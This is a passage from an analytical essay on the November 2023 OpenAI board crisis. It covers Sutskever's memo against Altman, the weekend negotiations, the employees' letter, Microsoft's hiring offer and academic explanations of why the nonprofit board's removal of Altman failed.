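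A dispute over Toner's own seat made the numbers more important. In October 2023 she published a paper that OpenAI's lawyer, at the deposition, said criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered that the paper praised Anthropic but no longer remembered the criticism. He had thought publishing it was a strange thing for a director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported her leaving.

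Both sides have a reasonable case. An ordinary company would not expect one of its directors to praise a competitor in public. But OpenAI's Charter put its mission ahead of commercial success and committed it to helping a safety-conscious rival in some circumstances. A director who studied AI policy could argue that comparing developers on safety served that mission.

If Toner had resigned without being replaced, Altman would have been no safer, because the other three critics would have been a majority of the five remaining members. Replacing her with a supporter of Altman would have protected him, because removing him would still have taken four signatures and the board would have had only three critics.

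In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Mowshowitz accuses Altman of lying to try to force Toner off the board. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed her departure, but he could not remember the details, so his testimony neither supports nor refutes the accusation. He had supported her departure while he was already considering removing Altman, and on 17 November he voted with her to remove him.

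### Sutskever's memos

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to the outside directors. After several discussions, one or all of them asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots to support what he was saying. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. Sutskever already believed that the board should dismiss Altman.

He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. The New Yorker reports a total of about 70 pages, which may include the Brockman memo, since Mowshowitz describes the 70 pages as a case against both men.

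Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors because he expected that if Altman learned of their discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a self-deleting email because he feared a leak, although he described this only as a general worry. Copies survived with lawyers. But a disappearing message is a poor way to give evidence to directors who are about to dismiss a chief executive, because they need to reread it, discuss it with their own lawyers and show it to staff who demand an explanation.

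Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots, including text messages between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. Sutskever said he had fully believed what she told him.

Sutskever had seen some of the events himself. Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Sutskever considered this lying. Other passages relied on what people had told him. He wrote that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also repeated something Murati had said about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer and did not ask Brockman about it.

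OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with him and asked which of the people in it he had consulted:

| Person | Connection with the memo | Did Sutskever check with them? |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | Original source of the Y Combinator story | No |
| Jason Kwon | His opinion on the GPT-4 Turbo review was in dispute | No |
| Diane Yoon | Attended meetings between Murati and Altman that Sutskever cited as evidence of retaliation | No |
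| Peter Welinder | Listed as a witness | No, and he knew of no other director who had |
| Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder | Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to them | He did not know whether anyone had |

When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to these people, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded second-hand information as a reason to investigate further. He also called the process rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. These admissions weaken the memo as proof of particular events, but they are not a retraction, because he said he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

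Some support comes from outside this small group, in the notes of Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020. They describe a dispute during a deal with Microsoft. Amodei had asked Altman to protect the Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI safely, then found a contract clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. According to The New Yorker, Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. The complaints are harder to explain as one executive's grievance because Amodei's account does not depend on Murati and concerns events years before she supplied the screenshots.

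### Management or safety

Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he undermined her as technology chief. She called her criticism "completely management related". She wanted him to lead clearly and stop making her very difficult job harder.

Mowshowitz reads the whole conflict this way. He thinks the attempt to dismiss Altman was mostly about lying and ordinary business problems, and that people who later blamed it on the AI safety movement were wrong. Much of the memo fits this reading. One complaint was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Such indecision may be bad leadership, but a director cannot judge from it whether a model is dangerous.

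Honesty also mattered to the directors because, as McCauley explained, the nonprofit structure relied on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. She had believed that this structure could resist pressure from investors. She listed the board's concerns as complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight. She also feared that the nonprofit was no longer meaningfully overseeing the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. If a chief executive misleads colleagues about staffing or strategy, directors who depend on him for information about safety reviews have grounds to doubt that information too.

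This argument supports supervising Altman more closely, and perhaps dismissing him, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was about to release something dangerous. Toner said that the decision had no single cause and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior". The directors could not point the staff to one model or decision and explain what they wanted to stop.

### How information reached the directors

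Information about the models passed through several people before it reached the board, and any of them could leave things out. Engineers built and tested the models, and the DSB reviewed them before release. Executives such as Murati knew what had happened in these reviews, and Altman briefed the directors. Brockman, the board's chairman, could have been a second source, but he was also OpenAI's president and worked under Altman. Sutskever was the only other employee on the board.

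The outsiders had little opportunity to observe the company themselves. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time and did not attend every meeting in person. McCauley came to the office about as often as the board met. Sutskever did not talk to either of them often in 2023 before he raised his concerns, and he found it hard to judge how well they knew the company's operations.

By the critics' account, what they learned came to them like this:

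| What the directors needed to know | What they got from Altman | What they learned in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| That OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT | No notice | Screenshots on Twitter, after the launch |
| Whether models had passed their safety reviews | Some inaccurate information, and no mention of India | An employee's question to McCauley, and Murati's screenshots |
| Whether the chief executive had outside interests | No disclosure that he owned the startup fund | |
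| How he dealt with other executives | His own account | Conversations with Sutskever and Murati, and the memo |

The directors normally got their information through Altman, the person they had to judge. Otherwise, they depended on luck or on an executive's willingness to take a risk. What they learned in these other ways was also more likely to be bad news, since employees rarely approach a director to report that a review went well. By late 2023 the directors had many reasons to distrust Altman's reports but no reliable alternative to them.

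If every accusation in the memo was true, the directors could not rely on the information they were being given. But they still would not have learned from the memo whether GPT-4 Turbo was safe.

The directors could have sought better information before they dismissed anyone. They could have required the DSB to report to them directly, asked to see its records, or appointed a committee to interview the people in the memo. These steps would have tested Sutskever's accusations and given the board a better view of the next release, whoever was chief executive. But each step would also have alerted Altman, because the people who kept the records and would be interviewed worked for him. The directors needed all four of their votes for a majority, so they had reason to fear what he would do in the meantime.

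Keeping quiet protected the directors' majority, but it also made their case depend heavily on Murati. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. The board removed him on 17 November and chose her as his temporary replacement.

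## 17 to 22 November 2023: the removal and its reversal

### Friday: the dismissal

By the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors had decided to dismiss Altman and told Mira Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. The directors did not consult Microsoft, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded as if she had been "run over by a truck".

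At noon San Francisco time on Friday, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was being removed. Sutskever then told Greg Brockman, the chairman, that he was also off the board, although the directors wanted him to stay on as OpenAI's president. This left a board of four. The 2016 bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove the others without warning.

In OpenAI's (2023) announcement that day, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It said it had reached this conclusion through a deliberative review but gave no example. It expressed "utmost confidence" in Murati and expected a seamless transition while it searched for a permanent chief executive.

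The directors could have given examples. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, includes one from the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Executives could have checked a claim like that against the DSB's records, but they had no way to check a general statement about candour.

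The staff met at two o'clock, and Sutskever defended the decision. An internal memo that reached the press told employees that the board had not acted because of malfeasance, which ruled out the explanation they might have accepted most easily. Brockman resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions three more departures that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

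According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified about reports that Altman and Brockman were also calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". If these second-hand reports were accurate, the board was competing for the employees' support and was poorly placed to win it. Altman and Brockman knew the employees personally, while Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who worked with them. He had misjudged how they would react, and said in his deposition that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

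### Saturday and Sunday: the talks

Altman was negotiating with the board by the next morning. Nadella texted him at 7:42 a.m. on Saturday to ask if he was free, and Altman replied that he was on a board call. Nadella wrote that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and was ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith offered to "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman answered "kk". Microsoft's support gave Altman an alternative if the talks with the board failed.

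Altman wanted the directors who had removed him to resign. The press reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle and then let a deadline pass. Investors were already preparing a list of replacements, which reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.

Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company, did not defend its decision. According to Khaleej Times, she pressed the directors to justify it more fully and thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

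Murati's position is still unclear. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes her as discussing his return with Altman while privately supporting the board's original decision. She had also supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, so she knew more of the case against Altman than any other executive. The directors had put someone in charge whose support they could not count on, and by Sunday she was reportedly planning to rehire Altman and Brockman.

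That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors of a proposal to combine the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He did not know who had approached whom. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic expressed "excitement" (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). Anthropic also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

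Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputed this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. In both accounts, a call took place but did not lead to a merger.

Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles were, but one would have been getting Microsoft's consent. GeekWire reports that the terms of Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it a say over any merger, and that it had an effective veto because it had put in 85% of the limited partners' money. A merger would have given the board the experienced AI lab managers it badly needed, but without giving OpenAI's employees a reason to work for them.

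On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters for more talks, which Nadella mediated. That night the directors refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly refused the job. Shear said publicly that the board had handled the removal very badly, and he promised to investigate it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by Monday afternoon Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, was calling on Shear to quit.

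The talks seemed to end around 3 a.m. New York time on Monday, according to Fortune (2023). Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues".

### Monday: the employees' letter

Employees began signing a letter to the board within hours. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had never provided written evidence, despite many requests. They said they might resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and the former director Will Hurd.

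Reported signature counts differ mainly because the number kept rising. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 on Monday morning, about 66% of a workforce of roughly 770. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the total above 700 by the afternoon. The figure most often given is 745 of 770, or 97%. The Irish Times reported 747 by the end of Monday, while Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 on Tuesday, which would leave no more than 45 employees who had not signed.

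Sutskever also signed, and because he was still a director, he was demanding his own resignation. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and promised to do everything he could "to reunite the company" (Fortune, 2023).

After he changed sides, the other three of the four directors still had a legal majority. They could pass any resolution at a meeting, though they could no longer act by unanimous written consent. But they had lost the only director who worked at OpenAI, who had also written the memo they relied on. The staff had little reason to believe the accusations now that the main witness against Altman wanted him back.

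Sutskever may have had several motives for changing his mind. Employees had pressed him to do so all weekend, according to The Irish Times. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, although he had a great deal at stake. At the 2026 trial, he valued his holding at about $7 billion, according to The American Bazaar. His other testimony suggests that he feared for OpenAI itself. He did not want it to merge with Anthropic, and he disagreed strongly with a comment Toner made about OpenAI's survival.

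As Sutskever remembered it, the executives warned the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely" no. The employees repeated her remark in their letter as evidence against the board.

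Toner's position was a defensible reading of the Charter, because OpenAI had put its mission ahead of its own commercial success. It could even have strengthened the board in negotiations, since a threat to destroy the company would not sway directors who would accept that outcome. But employees could also infer from it that the directors might sacrifice their company. The safety benefit was also doubtful, because Microsoft was offering to hire the same researchers, who would bring their knowledge of the models, and the nonprofit board would have had no authority over them there.

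### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

The employees had a large and immediate financial interest in the outcome. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The turmoil could lower the price buyers would pay for employees' stakes, and if Thrive withdrew, employees would get no cash for them until another buyer came along.

The Irish Times reported that Thrive was also leading the other investors' efforts to bring Altman back. Employees could see that the buyer of their shares wanted him in charge, so Thrive did not have to threaten anyone. Ibrahim Ajami of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that had not invested in OpenAI, said the chaos showed why such companies were so hard to underwrite. Thrive reportedly went ahead with the purchase after Altman's return.

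Investors had weaker legal options. Some were exploring lawsuits, and one person at a venture fund said legal action could come within a day, but did not say what kind. OpenAI's investors had accepted in writing that the board owed its duties to the nonprofit, so it is hard to see what they would have sued for, though they did not need to win in court if the employees left.

Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that the company had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. Divided equally among 770 people, that would be about $32 million each, though senior researchers would presumably have received far more than others. But the letter mentions only jobs, so many signatories may not have known how much Microsoft was prepared to pay.

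An example with invented numbers shows what Microsoft's offer changed for one employee. The employee's equity is worth 100 if Altman returns and the share sale goes ahead. Under a chief executive chosen by the board, it is worth 50 if most colleagues stay and 10 if most leave. Microsoft's offer is worth 60. The example assumes that anyone who signs will leave if the board refuses to give way.

| What happens | The employee signs | The employee does not sign |
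|---|---|---|
| Most colleagues sign and the board gives way | 100 | 100 |
| Most colleagues sign, the board refuses and they leave | 60 | 10 |
| Few colleagues sign and the board's chief executive stays | 60 | 50 |

Signing is never the worse choice here, and it is better whenever the board refuses. The same holds for any other numbers as long as Microsoft's offer is worth at least as much as the equity under the board's chief executive. If both are worth 50, signing makes no difference to the employee in the last row but is still better in the middle one.

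Without Microsoft's offer, the employee would have had to guess what everyone else would do. Suppose the best alternative was an ordinary job elsewhere, worth 30 because the new employer would not replace the lost equity. Leaving would still be better than staying if most colleagues left, since the employee would get 30 instead of 10, but it would be worse if most stayed, when staying was worth 50. A mass resignation would then have depended on each person trusting the others to go. Microsoft's offer removed much of the risk of leaving while others stayed.

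Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. But the details of Microsoft's research team were unclear, and Altman's move there was reportedly not final (Fortune, 2023). The employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign", so signing did not commit them to leaving. This made the letter easier to sign but weaker evidence of what they would do.

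The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that employees cared only about money, which was not true of everyone, and leaves out loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and the discomfort of being among the last few not to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, she thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating.

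Campbell had some reason to play down her support for Altman, since she was testifying for Musk's side and had left OpenAI after it dissolved her team. But she also told the jury that Musk's AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which did not help Musk's case. Her explanation makes sense, because a safety researcher could dislike Altman's leadership and still prefer that he and his staff work under OpenAI's nonprofit board rather than at Microsoft, which had no such board.

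The number of signatures does not measure how many people would have left. Campbell, for example, signed a threat to join Microsoft because she hoped nobody would have to carry it out. The board could not tell signatories like her from those who were ready to leave on Tuesday.

### What the board could not run without

Any chief executive the directors chose would have needed Microsoft's computers and the rest of the money it had pledged. Nadella said on Monday that he would keep backing Altman, whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft. The directors could see how much they depended on him even without a threat to cut off the computers.

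Nadella was also in a better position than the directors if the talks failed. Microsoft would keep its partner if Altman returned to OpenAI. If he did not, Microsoft would get many of the people who had built the models and keep its licence to OpenAI's existing technology, while the board would keep the company's name, its rights and a much smaller workforce.

He still did not want to hire everyone. In his deposition he called it "definitely not my preferred thing" but said it would be worse if the staff went to a competitor. He testified at the trial that he had been very worried about a mass departure, which would have hurt both companies. His offer protected Microsoft against that loss, but it also made a mass departure more likely by giving employees somewhere to go together.

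The directors depended on OpenAI's executives even more directly. Murati oversaw research, products and safety, Brad Lightcap was chief operating officer, and Jason Kwon was chief strategy officer. Over the weekend, all three reportedly pushed for a new board. If they had resigned, the directors would have had to find people who knew how to keep ChatGPT running, deal with Microsoft and decide which research to continue.

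Shear could not do this alone, because he had never worked at OpenAI and took over on Sunday night without the support of the people who would report to him. Dozens of employees reportedly responded to his appointment by announcing their resignations. On Monday evening Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were continuing and would resume in the morning.

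Customers added to the pressure on the directors. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI customers were contacting Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, because they wanted a backup supplier. Each day without a settlement would have made OpenAI less valuable to whoever ended up running it, so a long dispute hurt the directors' position even if no employee had yet left for Microsoft.

The directors still held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said they were prepared to test whether the employees would really quit. They may have been right to doubt that everyone who signed would quit, but they could have found out only by letting people leave. OpenAI might have been unable to operate if even a minority had left, especially if it included the senior researchers and the engineers who maintained its systems.

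### Tuesday: the settlement

By Tuesday the main question was who would sit on the new board. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith while Shear talked to the directors. Scott replied "Strong strong no" to one name. The names were blacked out when the exhibit containing these texts first became public, but GeekWire later identified the candidate as Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to William "Bing" Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

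Microsoft had no formal role in choosing the directors, and Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Legally, the board could have done so. But Altman asked whether one candidate would "be ok" with Nadella, who answered "No", and later asked whether the Microsoft executives could "live with" the final proposal. These questions suggest that Altman needed their agreement.

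The candidates were mostly experienced executives. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up". A nonprofit worried about safety could reasonably have had the same aim, but it does not help directors decide when to hold back a model. Campbell later testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

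Altman proposed a three-member board with Taylor as chairman, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would oversee an inquiry into the dismissal. Smith worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom he called smart but "mercurial". Altman was also unhappy with the terms, but wrote that he wanted to save the company.

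OpenAI announced his return late on Tuesday night in San Francisco, which was already 22 November on the East Coast. The exchange looked roughly like this:

| Who | What they gained | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | His job as chief executive and the departure of three directors who had voted to remove him | His seat on the board, and his freedom from an inquiry |
| Brockman | His return to the company | His seat and the chairmanship |
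| The directors who removed Altman | An inquiry, a continuing seat for D'Angelo and a board with no OpenAI employees | The seats of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, and the dismissal itself |
| Microsoft | A working partnership with OpenAI, without the $25 billion cost of hiring its staff | The chance to bring the whole team in-house |
| The staff | Altman's return and a share sale that could go ahead | Their demand that every director resign |

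The outgoing directors secured more than the employees had wanted them to. Altman and Brockman no longer had votes on the board, and an inquiry could in principle confirm the accusations and lead to a second dismissal. But D'Angelo had only one of the three votes, so Taylor and Summers could outvote him on the inquiry, the choice of further directors and whether to keep Altman.

An obvious weakness of the inquiry was that Altman had helped choose the people who would judge him. Smith's worry about Summers shows that the outcome was still uncertain when Altman agreed to the inquiry. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of either man. The directors had secured a promise that someone would examine the evidence, but most of them would no longer be on the board to read the results or act on them.

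### The board's unsafe control actions

The *STPA Handbook*'s four kinds of unsafe control action separate the decision to remove Altman from the way the board carried it out. Several of the faults would have been faults even if every accusation against him was true:

| Kind of fault | What happened in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The board gave no specific reason and had no permanent successor ready |
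| The action causes harm in the circumstances | The board took away Brockman's seat while counting on him to stay as president |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Microsoft heard minutes before Altman did, and the search for a permanent chief executive followed the dismissal |
| The controller stops a continuing action too soon | The board replaced Murati after two days, and Shear lost the job about two days later |

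The lack of a successor mattered most. The directors told Murati the night before, but that did not establish whether she would defend the decision to the staff. They could have asked her to commit to that before they acted, or agreed terms with an outsider. If they could find nobody, they would at least have known how weak their position was while they still had other choices.

Removing Brockman from the board was harmful for a similar reason. It protected the four directors' control of the board, but it also gave a popular co-founder his own grievance. The directors asked him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, and they had no replacement ready if he refused.

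Dismissing Altman took a single decision, but the board then had to keep a new management in place, and it changed course on that twice. It appointed Murati on Friday, expressing "utmost confidence" in her, and replaced her with Shear on Sunday. About two days later, before Shear had time to carry out the investigation he had promised, the directors agreed to bring Altman back.

Whether the directors gave way too soon depends on how many employees would have left. A few more days might have brought enough of them back to work under Shear if most were bluffing, but if most were serious, waiting would have left OpenAI with few staff and strengthened Microsoft. The directors had no good way to find out in advance, and by Monday even Sutskever was siding with the employees.

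The late warning to Microsoft is easier to defend. Nadella worked closely with Altman, and a leak before noon on Friday could have given Altman time to win over one of the four directors. Calling Nadella the night before would have carried much of the same risk and still left Microsoft little time to prepare. But the directors could have prepared an explanation to give Nadella as soon as they had told Altman. Nadella testified that he never received any explanation beyond the public statement.

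The board kept withholding its reasons after the announcement, when it no longer needed surprise. By then Murati and the other executives were asking for the reasons, and the directors already had Sutskever's memo. The directors may have worried about being sued, or about exposing the people who had helped them. Publishing the memo's screenshots could have revealed Murati as their main source while she was running the company and talking to Altman about his return.

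## Why the removal failed: explanations tested against other boards

Some critics blame the directors for the failed removal, saying they acted hastily and never gave their reasons. Others argue that any directors would have lost, because the board had the votes but the company could not run without Microsoft and the staff. Toner and McCauley, who lost their seats in the settlement, concluded that companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves when so much money is at stake, and that governments must restrain them.

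These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If the directors were at fault, OpenAI needed better ones, but better directors would also have lost if the problem was dependence on others. The OpenAI crisis alone is not enough to separate the explanations, because the haste, the dependence and the money were all present at once, but other boards have had some of these problems without the rest.

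### The directors' conduct

Within days of the crisis, the Swiss business school IMD published an article criticizing the "desperate amateurishness" of the dismissal, which led to two interim chief executives. Employees had already called the directors incompetent in their letter, and Sutskever later said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, go further. They think that personalities caused the split and that the board may have acted out of self-interest. In their account, the directors felt left out after Altman met investors in the Middle East. Sutskever felt slighted by another employee's promotion to his own level and threatened to quit. Altman objected to Toner's paper partly because he feared it could cause OpenAI trouble under competition law.

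If Sutskever acted out of wounded pride, that would be a reason to check his memo carefully, but it would not explain why the removal failed. Directors with petty motives could still have succeeded if they had found a chief executive the staff would work for.

Hwang and Lund also argue that a nonprofit's purpose can partly fill the role that shareholders play elsewhere, because people who joined for the mission will defend it from inside. They offer the OpenAI crisis as an example. OpenAI had used its mission to recruit researchers away from better-paying companies, and the employees' letter accused the directors of undermining that mission. If Hwang and Lund are right, the revolt was a safeguard that worked. But the employees also had a share sale at stake, and either motive could have led them to sign. Only a dispute in which defending the mission cost the staff money could distinguish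 the two motives. The directors thought this was such a dispute, but they never persuaded the staff.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, blame the directors' position more than their characters. They define "guardians" as people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that guardians can do too much, as well as too little as critics usually expect, because nobody can dismiss them and no reward depends on whether the mission succeeds. They count OpenAI as a double failure because the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and afterwards Altman was still in charge while some of the researchers with the strongest reputation for caring about safety left to start competitors.

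The second half of that charge is weaker than the first. Fried and Reiter name Murati among the safety-minded researchers, but she testified that her complaints about Altman were about management. The departures also came after the removal had failed, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened if it had succeeded.

### Votes without staff or computers

A chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about public companies with a social purpose. In the theory, a bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to drop the purpose and earn more. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who value the purpose sell. Boards expect this and drop the purpose first to avoid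 a takeover. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and their remedies take power away from shareholders.

OpenAI had already done that, since its investors could not elect or remove directors. But it paid its staff and Microsoft partly in claims on future profits. The chapter calls both groups "superstakeholders" because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also cripple the company by leaving. The employees' stakes were growing fast. The sale to Thrive Capital that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

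Pay in shares also changes how much risk an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a cautious plan keeps a company worth 100, while a risky plan has a 20% chance of making it worth 1,000 and an 80% chance of ruining it. An employee with 1% of the shares has a stake worth 1 under the cautious plan and an average of 2 under the risky one (20% of 10). An employee with only a salary gains nothing from the risky plan and will probably lose the job. AI researchers can easily find another job, so they would lose less than most people if the company were ruined.

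The chapter suggests two ways to weaken this incentive. A company could grant staff more shares if it avoids accidents and meets safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and such grants usually pay out after three years, while the worst dangers may come later. It could also pay staff in cash instead of shares, raising the money through, for instance, bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would lend that much on those terms. The chapter admits that its account of the crisis is partly guesswork, and a profit motive does not explain a signatory like Rosie Campbell, who feared that Microsoft would care less about safety.

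*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) appeared in the Harvard Business Review within weeks of the crisis. Its main argument, according to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell, is that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues was in effect a way to buy OpenAI without paying OpenAI's shareholders. Tallarita argues that any company that binds itself with strict rules has this weakness, because its people can take what they know to a company without such rules.

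Tallarita doubts that tighter drafting would help. He argues that the people who designed OpenAI's structure had little reason to rule out profit completely, since they needed investors. In his view, a company that did rule it out would raise less money than a competitor that left the question vague, and would fall behind.

Tax law did not protect OpenAI from this either. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, 2024) explains that an American charity that shares a business with investors generally has to keep control of it and be able to put its charitable purposes first, or it risks its tax exemption. OpenAI's partnership agreement required the business to put those purposes first. But these rules test formal authority, and the nonprofit could meet them while depending on Microsoft for its computers.

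Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, explain why outside investment particularly threatens a nonprofit like OpenAI's. Some nonprofits own a business to earn money for charity, while others own one to make it operate in a certain way, such as developing AI responsibly. Investors may argue about dividends with an owner that wants profits, but they largely share its goal. They have good reason to pressure an owner that wants to forgo profits, and the more the company needs their capital, the harder it is for the owner to refuse.

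### The argument in *The Economist*

In May 2024, *The Economist* published Toner and McCauley's *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024). They recalled joining the board, in 2021 and 2018 respectively, with cautious optimism about OpenAI's experiment, and wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI. Their experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They added, in a line quoted by TIME (2024), that without external oversight such self-regulation "will end up unenforceable".

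Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman and accused him of a long pattern of behaviour that had undermined the board's oversight. Their article's two explanations are hard to reconcile. Replacing Altman with a more open chief executive might have made the structure work if his behaviour was the main problem, but it would not have helped for long if the main problem was profit. Blaming profit also reflects better on the former directors than blaming their own preparation.

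Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, replied a few days later. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the reply, WilmerHale found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Taylor and Summers noted that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact, a phrase quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

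The reply only weakly addresses Toner's main complaint, that Altman had misled the directors. WilmerHale's list of things that did not motivate the board leaves out his honesty with it, and his openness with new directors who had power over his future is weak evidence of how he treated their predecessors. The finding about safety is stronger because it agrees with the testimony that no single dangerous model lay behind the decision. The removal is therefore a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product, since the directors never tried to stop one.

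Neither side explained why the removal failed. Taylor and Summers were defending Altman's place at OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley were using the company's history to argue for regulation. Within a week of the settlement, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had already argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that only government regulation could slow AI down.

Tallarita reached the same conclusion by a different argument. The law gives a company's board the right to decide whatever its contracts do not foresee. That works when the board can still act on its decision, but not if the company has lost control of its AI and cannot switch it off. He therefore wants governments to apply legal controls like those on nuclear and biological materials. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports that he considers such public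 control inevitable. He still sees some use for boards in the meantime, and recommends directors with more varied outlooks and enough time for the job.

### Boards that did not hear the warnings

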